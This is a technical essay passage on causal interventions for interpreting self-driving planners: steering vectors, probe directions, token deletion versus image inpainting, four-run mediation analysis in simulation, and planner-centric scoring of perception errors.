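Taş and Wagner also tested whether a control vector could correct for a change in driving style. They altered the Waymo recordings so that vehicles drove at about half their original speed during the forecast period. The network's average error on these recordings was 3.27, and applying the control vector at a strength of −50 reduced it to 1.17. This shows that the control vector can slow a forecast while keeping the path plausible, but any method that halves the forecast speed should do well on these recordings.

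It is less clear that the speed vector changes only speed. In these networks, it is just 11 degrees from the control vector that turns a pedestrian into a vehicle, and about as close to the one for acceleration. Adding the speed vector therefore also adds most of the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. Taş and Wagner expected this overlap because vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it means that a changed forecast can't be attributed to speed alone.

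Stronger edits had other side effects. Adding the vector for turning left made one vehicle accelerate. A strong edit towards the right made a left-turning vehicle stop. Taş and Wagner suspect that this edit cancelled out the turn, so the network represented the vehicle as not having moved.

These edits change the forecast for the edited vehicle itself, so they don't show whether the ego vehicle would respond. An experimenter could test that by applying the speed vector to a lead car and measuring the forecast for the car behind it. The networks also receive past speed as an explicit input, so the experimenter could compare editing the hidden state with changing that input.

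### Learned features in GTRS and iPad

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to find features, without choosing a property such as speed in advance. They studied GTRS and iPad, two planners that propose many paths from camera images and choose the one with the best predicted score. GTRS predicts separate scores for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other aspects of driving.

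Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature with its dataset mean only to trace which of these scores depended on it. A group of features that respond to a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to a correlation in the recordings, where a car close in front often means that both vehicles are near an intersection. For paths that would hit the car ahead, the same features had a much larger influence on the collision scores, as they should.

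To change the driving, they set three features of GTRS to zero instead. They chose these features because one seemed to harm several scores and the other two were closely related to it. The planner's overall score on NAVSIM rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score from the original planner's 0.524, so part of the gain only made up for that loss.

The altered planner stayed on the drivable area more often (0.875, up from 0.746) but made less progress (0.538, down from 0.638). It may have improved mainly by driving more cautiously, which would not require the three features to represent anything false. Zeroing three other features with a similar effect on progress would show whether the improvement was specific to these three.

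Each feature in this study belongs to a proposed path rather than a vehicle. Zeroing a "car ahead" feature therefore removes part of the planner's assessment of that path, which may depend on several cars and on the road. It doesn't delete a particular car or change where the planner expects that car to go.

### Does the planner use the direction that the probe found?

The main objection to probe edits is that a direction can predict a property well without being the one the planner uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that later layers may never use the property a probe detects. Even when they do, the probe's weights can be the wrong vector to add.

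Suppose a car's hidden vector has two numbers. The first is the car's speed, plus 1 if the car is about to turn left, and the second is just its speed. The best probe for left turns subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the vector of a car driving straight on at a speed of 5 changes it from (5, 5) to (6, 4). A car about to turn left at that speed would have the vector (6, 5), so the edit has also made the car look slower. The ego vehicle may then brake because of the lower speed rather than the turn.

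The alternative is to add the difference between the average vectors of turning and non-turning cars. If both groups drive at the same average speed, the difference is (1, 0), and the edit gives exactly (6, 5). If turning cars are usually slower, the difference also includes their lower speed. Taş and Wagner compute their control vectors from such differences, which helps explain why their vectors for speed and vehicle type are nearly the same.

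Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two approaches in three language models. They tested a range of directions between a probe adjusted for variation within each group and the plain difference of averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing the model's behaviour was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detecting the concept. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects on unrelated text, so that none could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more.

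A planner could differ from a language model in this respect, but Jeon and colleagues' failed edits are ambiguous for the same reason. When the behaviour-cloning policy didn't speed up, its output may not have depended on where the other vehicle was going, or the probe's weights may have missed the direction the policy uses to represent this. Their successful edits are more informative because they changed the decoded plan, though the change could still have come from something else the edit altered, such as the other vehicle's apparent speed.

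One remedy is to restrict the probe to directions that affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) did this in language models and found that the restricted probes were much better at changing behaviour, while their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that only an intervention, not the geometry of a probe's weights, can identify the features a model uses. In its language-model experiments, intervening on features chosen partly for their activity changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as intervening on those most closely aligned with the probe.

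For a driving planner, the most useful comparison would be to repeat Jeon and colleagues' edits with three vectors of equal length: the probe's weights, the difference of averages and a random direction. The experimenter could also measure side effects, much as Sadeghi and Becker did with unrelated text, by applying each edit to a distant vehicle that shouldn't affect the plan. If editing the distant vehicle changed the plan as much as editing the one ahead, the edit would be disturbing the network in general.

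Another check is to vary the strength of the edit. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, did this with single features in a camera-based planner and measured the path the planner selected. Their best feature for braking increased braking consistently in all 64 test scenes, and braking accounted for 71.5% of the feature's total effect on the six measured properties of the planner's output. This is a favourable example, because they chose the feature as the best of several hundred and tested it where it was most active. The feature also belongs to the ego vehicle's own vector, and they did not let the altered planner drive.

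Copying a real vector would avoid having to choose a direction. The experimenter could find two similar scenes, one in which the car ahead turns left and one in which it drives straight on, and copy the car's early-layer vector from the first to the second. The network itself would have produced this vector, but the copy would also carry over any other differences between the two cars. As a control, the experimenter could copy a vector from another car going straight. If only the turning car's vector made the ego vehicle drive as it does behind a turning car, that would be good evidence that the planner uses its prediction of the turn.

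## Whether these interventions give cleaner causal evidence than pixel edits

An experimenter who wants to know whether a planner brakes for a pedestrian can delete the pedestrian's token or paint the pedestrian out of the camera images. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose to edit tokens mainly because it is easier. It is a stronger claim that token edits also give cleaner causal evidence. With either method, a change in the plan shows how much the planner relies on the pedestrian only if four conditions hold:

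- The edit changes nothing except the pedestrian.
- The planner could receive the edited input in normal driving.
- The edited token or pixels hold all the information the planner has about the pedestrian.
- The planner processes the edited input in the same way as an ordinary one.

Deleting a pedestrian's token changes the rest of the scene less than painting over the pedestrian's pixels does, but it usually removes less of the information about the pedestrian. Either edit can produce an input unlike anything in the network's training data.

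### Side effects on the rest of the scene

Painting a pedestrian out of an image can leave a shadow on the road or a reflection in a shop window. The inpainting program also has to fill in the background behind the pedestrian, and it may blur the kerb or break the stripes of a crossing. If two cameras show the pedestrian, the filled-in backgrounds have to match.

Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to add a stop sign to a street scene. The editor put the sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars, so a change in the plan could have come from the missing cars rather than the sign.

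Editing only an object's own pixels can still affect what a network detects elsewhere in the image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to list the objects in photographs: a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and turns each into a token. They then removed the people from 21,634 images. For the ResNet-50, they blacked out the people; for the transformer, they dropped the tokens for the squares containing people. The ResNet-50's list of the remaining objects changed more often than the transformer's. In a driving planner, painting out a pedestrian might make the detector miss a cyclist beside them. Comparing the detections before and after the edit would show this.

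An experimenter can rule out such side effects by deleting the token after detection has finished. In their SparseDrive audit, Guo and colleagues ran the image network, the detector and the map network once per frame, stored the results, and reran only the planning head for each deletion. The head therefore received the same information about every other road user as before, although its attention could still weight those road users differently.

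### Black squares and impossible tokens

Jain and colleagues trace the problem to what they call missingness bias, in which a network responds to the material that replaces an object as if it were part of the scene. When they blacked out small squares in ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of an image was black, most of the ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with what was left. The vision transformer with the same squares dropped usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related one.

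This is good evidence for removing tokens instead of painting over pixels, but the type of network accounts for part of the difference. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer too, it showed less bias than the ResNet-50 but more than it had with dropped tokens. Black patches can still cause serious errors in transformers. Sridhar and colleagues' classifier, which labelled a visible tumour "healthy", was a vision transformer.

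Dropping image tokens doesn't work for every planner. The SparseDrive model that Guo and colleagues audited processes images with a ResNet-50, the same type of network whose predictions black squares distorted. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied uses a vision transformer, but convolutional layers then process the transformer's output as a complete grid, so the experimenter would have to fill the gap left by a dropped token. Jain and colleagues largely corrected the ResNet-50's sensitivity to black squares by removing half of each image's squares during training, but a planner retrained this way is no longer the one being audited.

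Token edits can also create inputs that never occur. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric reason. Suppose the normal values of two numbers in a vector fill a circle of radius $r$. An experimenter takes the first number from a vector at the circle's right edge and the second from a vector at its top edge. The combined vector is at a distance of

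$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, well outside the circle. The only shapes that avoid this problem are boxes whose sides line up with the axes, because only then can each number vary freely without regard to the other.

On a bend, a car's heading depends partly on its position. If an experimenter moves a car along the bend in PlanT 2.0's object list without changing its heading, the car may point off the road. Because the list states position and heading explicitly, the experimenter can see the mistake and correct the heading.

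It also matters whether an edited scene is impossible or only rare. A pedestrian can't move at 60 km/h, so a strange plan in response to one would reveal little about the planner. A construction site with a warning sign and no cones is absent from CARLA's standard scenarios but could well exist on a real road. When PlanT 2.0 drives into the sign, the crash counts as a planner failure even if unfamiliarity caused it. But the crash is weaker evidence of what PlanT 2.0 relies on at ordinary sites.

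With learned queries, nobody can tell by inspection whether an edited vector is normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models used in training language models, includes an automatic check. It collects a component's vectors from ordinary inputs, calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures how far an edited vector $a$ is from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

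By default, the library flags any vector with a $D$ above 2. It treats the edit as harmful if the output also changes by at least a tenth of the difference under study.

That threshold would not suit a planner's queries. For normally distributed vectors of $n$ numbers, $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{n}$. This is about 11 for vectors of 128 numbers, like those Jeon and colleagues edited in their traffic networks, so the check would flag almost every unedited vector. An experimenter could instead calculate $D$ for thousands of ordinary queries and flag an edited query if its $D$ is larger than 99% of those values. This would be an easy way to find out whether the zeros that Guo and colleagues wrote into SparseDrive are unusual for that model. The same check works for pixel edits when applied to the queries the detector produces from the painted image.

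### The expected response for the wrong reason

An edited vector can produce the response the experimenter hoped for even when it is unlike the network's ordinary vectors. Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs "A" when its score is above zero. Ordinary A inputs score 0.25 or 0.5, and ordinary B inputs score 0. Adding the average difference between A and B to two B inputs raises their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, so the network outputs "A" for both. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that is inactive for every ordinary input. When that edited vector is moved back among the ordinary A vectors, the unit switches off and the network no longer outputs "A".

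Similarly, if an experimenter adds a "turning left" vector to the token for the car ahead and the ego vehicle slows down, the cause may be a unit that no real car ever activates. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They recommend reporting how far the edited vectors depart from normal ones and repeating each test in different contexts. For a planner, varying the context could mean repeating a deletion at several speeds and on several kinds of road.

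An edited vector's departure from normal doesn't change the plan if the later layers ignore the direction of that departure. In one set of synthetic tests, though, the methods whose edited vectors were further from normal also transferred less well to new data, so distance from normal is a useful warning sign.

Deletion can also bring in backup components that do little in the intact network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies this in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must name the person who receives an object. One attention head (a component that performs its own attention step) contributes only 0.05 to the score margin for the right name. Switching off the heads that normally supply the name raises its contribution to 0.31. Another head goes from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

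As a result, removing more components can do less damage. Switching off the 26 heads known to perform this task reduced the margin by 4.75, but switching off all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The same could happen in UniAD if a car's query and its grid cells push the plan in opposite directions.

Deleting a car's query from UniAD removes the car from the object list but leaves it in the bird's-eye-view grid. The same mismatch arises when the tracker misses a car, so the experiment measures how the planner responds to a missed detection, which may be very different from its response to an empty road. Painting the car out of the images avoids some of this trouble, because every later stage works from the same edited scene.

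### Four runs in a simulator

In a simulator such as CARLA, the experimenter can remove the car itself and render the images again. Its shadow disappears as well, and the simulator supplies the true background. Combining this with token edits gives four runs of the planner on the same instant:

- **Intact:** the car is in the world and its token is in place.
- **Car removed:** the experimenter takes the car out of the world and renders the scene again.
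- **Token deleted:** the car stays in the world, but the experimenter deletes its token.
- **Token put back:** the car is gone from the world, but the experimenter inserts its token from the intact run.

Let $Y(w,t)$ be the planned slowing, where $w$ is 1 if the car is in the world and $t$ is 1 if its token is in place. The effect of the car then splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{through the token}} + \underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{around the token}} + \underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

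This is a form of mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits the early definitions to Robins and Greenland and to Pearl, and the split into three parts to VanderWeele. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the split to components of language models.

The term "natural indirect effect" is used in two ways. As Pearl defines it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), it corresponds to putting the token back in the empty scene. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for what a deletion measures, $Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)$, which is the part through the token plus the interaction.

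The table gives invented numbers for how much three hypothetical planners slow down. Each plans to slow by 7 m/s when a car is ahead and by 1 m/s, because of a bend, when the car is removed, so the car's total effect is always 6 m/s.

| Invented planner | Intact | Car removed | Token deleted | Token put back | Through token | Around token | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up evidence from the token and the grid | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
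| Brakes if either one shows the car | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Brakes only if both show the car | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For the planner that adds up its evidence, two thirds of the effect passes through the token and one third bypasses it. The effect does not divide this cleanly for the other two planners. Deleting the token gives a reliance of 0 for the planner that accepts either source and 6 for the one that needs both. Restoring the token gives 6 and 0, respectively.

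*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a medical example from Pearl and Mackenzie that matches the last row. A drug activates certain proteins, and the drug and proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works without the other, so both separate effects are zero even though the treatment works.

Experimenters should report the interaction rather than try to remove it. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, make a similar argument for medical research, where many analysts regard interaction as a nuisance. In a planner, the sign of the interaction matters for safety. The planner with an interaction of −6 still brakes if the detector misses the car, because it has a spare source of information, whereas the planner with an interaction of 6 stops braking if either source fails.

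Interactions in real networks can be large. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the attention head with the largest effect when put back (2.58) had an effect of only 0.29 when deleted. Their rankings of all the heads by the two methods were almost identical (correlation 0.996) when the two inputs being compared differed by one word, but the correlation was 0.51 on a task with less similar inputs, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

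For networks whose output varies smoothly, they also prove a limit on its size:

$$\lvert \text{interaction} \rvert \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert\, \lVert \delta_B \rVert\, K$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $K$ measures how sharply the rest of the network curves. The proof assumes that the component adds its output to a shared vector. A token in an attention list does not quite do this, so the limit is only a rough guide for planners. It suggests that a distant parked car will cause little interaction, because removing it changes few grid cells, while a lead car that fills the front camera's view may cause a lot.

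### Making the four runs comparable

When the experimenter deletes the car's token, the replacement should be whatever the planner has in that place when the car is absent from the scene, not zeros or an average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces an average vector, so the split has no meaning for one. In PlanT 2.0, the right replacement is no entry. In SparseDrive, the experimenter would check the run without the car and mask the query only if no other detection has taken its place.

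The token put back into the empty scene has to be complete. For SparseDrive, that means including the car's box, stored history and current feature vector. For any planner with a memory, the experimenter also has to replay the previous few seconds with the car missing from every frame.

Everything else should stay the same, including the other traffic and the ego vehicle's recorded motion. The total effect is then the car's effect on one plan, given how everyone has driven so far.

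The split also works for whole paths, as long as the experimenter subtracts coordinates before measuring distances. Suppose the token moves a waypoint 3 metres back and the bypass moves it 4 metres to the side, with no interaction. The waypoint moves 5 metres in total, so the distances don't add up even though there is no interaction. In SparseDrive, a jump from one candidate path to another would appear as interaction, but applying the split to the paths' scores avoids this.

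A fifth run could test pixel editing. The experimenter would paint the car out of the intact image and compare the resulting plan with the plan from the run without the car. Any difference is an error introduced by the painting, since the simulator's image without the car shows what the cameras would have recorded. If the errors were small over hundreds of scenes, the same painting program would be more credible on real recordings, where the scene can't be rendered again without the car.

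### Edited images and steered features in one planner

Gagvani and colleagues compared edits to images with edits to hidden features in a single planner. The planner takes one front-camera image, four seconds of the ego vehicle's motion and a route command, and combines them into a vector of 384 numbers. It uses this vector to propose 50 paths and choose one. A sparse autoencoder represents the vector as a combination of at most 24 out of 384 features.

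The image edits started from 1,000 scenes in a Waymo dataset. A vision-language model proposed a suitable change for 615 of them, and an image editor carried it out. The main analysis used 193 traffic lights changed from green to red, 95 changed from red to green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. The ego motion and route command stayed fixed, and the measured outcome was how much each hidden feature changed.

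In a separate test, they amplified one feature at a time and measured how much more the planner braked. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, and the planner uses it to respond to red lights, amplifying the feature should increase braking.

The agreement was positive but weak. Among the features that responded most to edits that should make a vehicle stop, a feature's response to the edited images and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues call the agreement moderate, but this correlation means that the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking.

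The low figure doesn't show which method is at fault. Gagvani and colleagues suggest that imperfect edits may have made the comparison less clear, and that some features respond to an image but have little influence on braking. The design probably weakened the agreement too, because they steered each feature in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active, not in the edited scenes. An image edit also changes many features at once, while steering changes one.

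They also compared each feature's association with braking in ordinary driving to the effect of steering that feature, and found a correlation of 0.434 across 270 features. This is higher than the correlation for edited images, but the two comparisons cover different features, so the gap is not evidence that the image edits were poor.

A mediation test on these features would be more informative. The experimenter would change a light from green to red, run the planner on the edited image, and then reset the most responsive features to their values from the original image. If the planner no longer braked, its response to the red light would depend on those features in that scene. If it still braked, other features would be sufficient to produce the response.

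The study also gives a reason to repeat any image edit with different route commands and ego motion. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner with three route commands and two histories of ego motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the hidden features, and the image in combination with the command or the ego motion accounted for another 18.5%. An added pedestrian may therefore affect this planner quite differently at a standstill and at 20 km/h.

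The comparison is only indirect evidence about deleting object tokens, because amplifying a feature of the planner's own vector is different from deleting another road user. Most of the image edits also added something or changed a light, and only 14 removed a pedestrian.

### Explicit lists, learned queries and dense features

Token edits are clearly the better method for a planner with an explicit list of objects. If no other input shows the car, information about it can reach the plan only through its token. Deleting the token then gives the same run as removing the car, and the interaction is zero. Deletion therefore measures the car's total effect on the plan without a simulator or painting the car out of the image. The experimenter still has to keep the list's order from affecting the result and to distinguish rare scenes from impossible ones.

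In planners with learned queries, deleting a car's query gives cleaner evidence than a pixel edit only about the effect of that query. The rest of the network's information about the car remains. Even in VAD, whose ego query has no direct access to the grid, a small change after deletion doesn't show that the car has little effect on the plan. Removing the car from the images measures its total effect better, provided the edit is good.

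On real recordings, where the experimenter can't render the scene again, it makes sense to use both methods. A leftover shadow can't affect a deletion that starts from stored detections, and a bypass path inside the network can't restore a car that has been painted out of every image. If both edits make the planner stop braking, that is much stronger evidence that it relies on the car than either result alone. If only painting out the car does, either a bypass path or a painting error could explain it, and the four runs in a simulator could tell them apart.

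Some planners, such as PARA-Drive, compute the plan from dense features rather than object tokens. Masking grid cells in these planners requires deciding which cells contain the car and which feature values represent empty road. Changing the images avoids both decisions, so a good image edit is the cleaner method for these planners. HUGSIM, the simulator in which Look tested UniAD, can insert a car into a reconstruction of a real drive. Rendering the same moment with and without that car is cleaner still, because both images come from the same program and neither has a painted background.

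## What these interventions miss about perception

An experimenter can delete a pedestrian's token only if the detector found the pedestrian. Deletion therefore tests what a planner does with detected objects. It can't show how often the detector makes mistakes or what a typical mistake looks like.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) writes the output of perception as the true state of the world, $W$, plus an error $\varepsilon$:

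$$\text{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

The paper focuses on missed objects and measurement noise. An experimenter can imitate these and other perception errors by editing the planner's object list, but each edit leaves out some part of the real error.

| Perception error | Closest edit | What the edit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Object never detected | Insert a token for it and see whether the plan changes | Faint traces of the object that the planner already had |
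| Late or flickering detection | Delete the token in some frames and restore it in others | The planner's memory, unless the experimenter edits that too |
| Wrong position or speed | Change the attribute | The way an error persists or drifts between frames |
| Phantom object | Insert a token | Whatever in the images caused the phantom |
| Fog or glare | Delete or shift many tokens together | Damage to map elements and grid features |

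In their SparseDrive audit, Guo and colleagues deleted only detections with a confidence above 0.25, so the audit has no results for pedestrians the detector missed. Inserting objects can partly fill this gap. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) adds hypothetical objects to a planner's input to find where an undetected object would change the decision, and uses the results to choose where to run the detector. In simulation, on 155 routes with three random seeds each, this method missed the fewest situations that required braking, significantly fewer than two of the alternatives, and caused the fewest unnecessary episodes of hard braking. The test covers only braking, because steering followed a fixed route regardless of traffic. Hypothetical objects also can't show how often a detector misses real objects in places where a miss would change the decision.

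Fog and glare are harder to imitate because they affect many objects at once. Suppose a detector misses each of the two approaching cars at the T-junction where the ego vehicle waits in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the detector misses both cars in 1% of frames. If fog causes every miss and always hides both cars together, the detector misses both in 10%. Deleting the cars one at a time gives each a reliance of zero, so the audit would not detect a failure that fog makes ten times as common.

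### A real miss lasts longer than one frame

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares three detection systems with the labelled objects in two datasets. In one nuScenes scene, a system that combines cameras with a laser scanner missed a car directly ahead for 38 frames, which is 19 seconds at two labelled frames per second and almost the whole scene. In another scene, a phantom car stayed some 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if no detection lies within two metres of its centre, so some of their misses are misplaced boxes that a planner could still use.

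How long a detector misses an object matters because the ego vehicle keeps moving. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary car 20 metres away needs a steady deceleration of 2.5 m/s² to stop in time. If the detector finds the car half a second late, the required deceleration rises to 3.3 m/s². It rises to 5 m/s² after a one-second delay and 10 m/s² after a second and a half, which is about the limit of emergency braking. Deleting the car's token on one recorded frame produces the same plan change whether the detector would have found the car half a second later or not at all.

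A one-frame deletion can also make a planner look more robust than it is, because a planner with memory may use information stored from the previous frame. Guo and colleagues avoided this by clearing SparseDrive's memory before each frame, but a planner without memory cannot compensate for even a brief missed detection. The test can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a real miss, depending on whether the experimenter clears the memory.

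The deleted objects also differ from the ones detectors miss, which tend to be distant, dark or partly hidden. Experimenters delete objects that the detector picked up clearly, so the bird's-eye-view grid in a planner like UniAD still represents a deleted car clearly. The grid may represent a car missed at night only weakly, so a planner could pass the deletion test by using the grid and still hit that car.

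How long a phantom lasts also matters. Kaul and colleagues score each phantom by multiplying the average braking it would require by its duration. A phantom that required gentle braking (1.46 m/s²) for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² for a second and a half scored 9.5 m/s. On nuScenes, the detection system AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but the total score of its phantoms was 50% higher. These scores are useful for ranking errors, but they don't predict how much a vehicle would slow, because the calculation uses the recorded speed in every frame, as if the vehicle never reacted. This is how the worst phantom could score 200 m/s.

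### How much driving performance do perception errors cost?

Renz and colleagues replaced PlanT's true object list with the output of a detector. The driving score fell from 81.36 to 57.66, and collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.31 to 0.97 per kilometre.

Detection errors probably account for only part of that 23.7-point fall, because the second version also had a narrower view. It received vehicles only in front of the ego vehicle and up to 16 metres to the sides, while the privileged version received them in all directions up to 30 metres. Leaving out vehicles behind the ego vehicle lowered the privileged version's score to 72.86. Renz and colleagues didn't narrow PlanT's side view separately, but they did for PlanCNN, the comparison planner that works from an overhead picture. Reducing its side view from 30 to 19.2 metres lowered its score by 10.75 points.

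If PlanT lost as much, the narrower view alone would lower its score to about 62, and everything else would account for the remaining four or five points. This estimate is rough because it combines two planners and PlanT's scores varied by five or six points between runs. The second version also had to predict its route from sensor data, which could explain some of those remaining points. Running PlanT on only the true objects within the detector's field of view would give a much better estimate.

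True object lists also contain things that no sensor could detect. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system that gets every road user within 60 metres from the simulator's data, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what the system could achieve with real sensors. A deletion test might show that such a planner relies strongly, and with good reason, on the hidden pedestrian's token, but a vehicle on the road would have no token for that pedestrian.

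The gap was much smaller in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, where PLUTO lost about three points when it received VAD's camera-based queries instead of true objects. One likely reason is that PLUTO's planner learned to drive from those queries, whereas the detector in the PlanT experiment was not optimised for PlanT. Queries can also carry more information than a list of boxes.

Accurate input is of limited use to a planner if it is poorly represented. Diffusion Planner, another privileged planner in the same paper, describes each lane by a fixed number of points. Many lanes in CARLA are over 100 metres long, so few of those points fell near the ego vehicle. Cropping the lanes to the local area raised the driving score from 37.80 to 58.78, a far larger change than the drop in PLUTO's score when it no longer received true objects.

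### Keeping the perception and exchanging the planner

Two studies from November 2026 give similar perception to different planners instead of editing what perception delivers. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, the PLUTO and VAD planners had nearly identical perception modules, but their driving scores were 61.37 and 44.31. The paper then changed PLUTO's design in steps towards VAD's.

| Planner, with VAD-style perception | Driving score |
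|---|---|
| PLUTO's planner | 61.37 |
| Without candidate paths along the route | 60.01 |
| Also using VAD's method of forecasting traffic | 58.39 |
| VAD's planner | 44.31 |

Most of the difference comes from the last step. VAD's planner outputs a series of small movements and adds them up, so a constant error of 5 centimetres per movement grows to 1.5 metres after 30 movements. Making it output positions directly raised its score to 47.48. This change, the confidence filter and the heavier weight on planning errors together brought VAD to 56.38.

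These results are good evidence that VAD's planner wastes much of what its perception provides. They don't completely isolate the planner, though. VAD trains perception and planning together, so giving planning errors more weight may also have improved the features that reach the planner.

Look's exchange is cleaner in this respect because it kept UniAD's perception network fixed and replaced the learned planner with rule-based ones. But it doesn't establish the cause of most of UniAD's 182 collisions. Look attributes 31 of them to the planner. In another 20 scenarios, the best replacement avoided hitting a car but didn't complete the route, and in the remaining 131 it hit a car, as UniAD had.

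Those 131 can't count as perception failures, because the replacement may have planning faults and some collisions may have been unavoidable. Look did not run the replacement on the simulator's true boxes. If the replacement avoided one of these collisions when given the true boxes, perception would be the likely cause.

In scenarios where the simulator had placed a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it 39% of the time and the replacement planner 16%. The replacement did no better than UniAD's planner when other cars steered towards the ego vehicle. UniAD's forecasts did not include those turns, so every planner that used the forecasts received the same wrong information.

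The gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, and only 4.0 points where the replacement was much slower, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement.

An exchange like this can show that perception supplied enough information for a better drive, which deletion can't show because it tests only the planner already in place. But deletion can identify which objects UniAD's planner relied on in each frame. The exchange doesn't identify them, and two planners with the same score could rely on quite different objects.

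The two methods would work well together on Look's 131 unexplained collisions. If UniAD had listed the car before the crash, deleting its query would show whether the planner was responding to it. If UniAD had not listed the car, the experimenter could insert a query from a similar scene in which the tracker found a car. If the plan then avoided the car, that would point to the missed detection as the cause.

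A project at Carnegie Mellon University tried to separate perception from planning in the RAP model by comparing its internal features with its plans. Adding stop signs and other traffic signs to the camera images changed the features but left the planned path almost unchanged. The project concludes that RAP's encoder perceives the signs but its planner does not use them. That is plausible, but almost any visible edit would change the features. A probe that could distinguish a stop sign from a blank board using those features would be stronger evidence that the encoder represents the sign's meaning.

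The project also inserted pedestrians into 144 scenes. At 3 m/s, RAP planned to stop in 48.61% of scenes, and in 96.53% when the input indicated that the vehicle was already braking. The project takes this as evidence that perception is not why RAP fails to stop. However, a planner that simply continues braking would also stop more often, whether or not it had detected the pedestrian. Repeating the test without pedestrians would distinguish the two explanations.

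### Scoring detection errors by their effect on the plan

Ordinary detection scores give a missed parked car and a missed pedestrian in the road much the same weight. Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how far its errors move a plan. They trained a planner on true object positions, using more than 1.2 million paths of labelled cars in nuScenes. For each future moment, this planner outputs a probability for every position the ego vehicle might occupy. Their metric, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares these probabilities when the planner receives the true objects $o^{*}$ and when it receives the detector's output $A(s)$:

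$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^{*})\ \|\ p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that the sum covers moments up to four seconds ahead and that a perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose that, at one such moment, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities reverse, the divergence is 1.76. If it misses a parked car and they shift only to 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.011, about 160 times smaller.

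PKL is therefore much like a deletion experiment on a privileged planner, except that the edits come from a detector's real mistakes. For a planner that outputs a single path, *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) relates the divergence to the squared distance between the two plans, which is close to how deletion studies measure plan change.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows why the consequences of detection errors need to be measured separately from accuracy. One detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was about the same when the ego vehicle was stationary (0.49) as at the lowest driving speeds (0.51). Its PKL, which measures how much detection errors affect the plan, was about ten times as high at those speeds (1.35, compared with 0.13 when stationary). The two measures also diverged in rain and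 at night, although this doesn't establish whether bad weather makes a detector miss several objects together.

PKL's main weakness is that it depends on one reference planner. If that planner uses parked cars to work out where the road runs, the metric will penalise a detector for missing parked cars. According to the 2020 analysis, the planner also isn't given the destination, so it can't determine whether to turn at an intersection.

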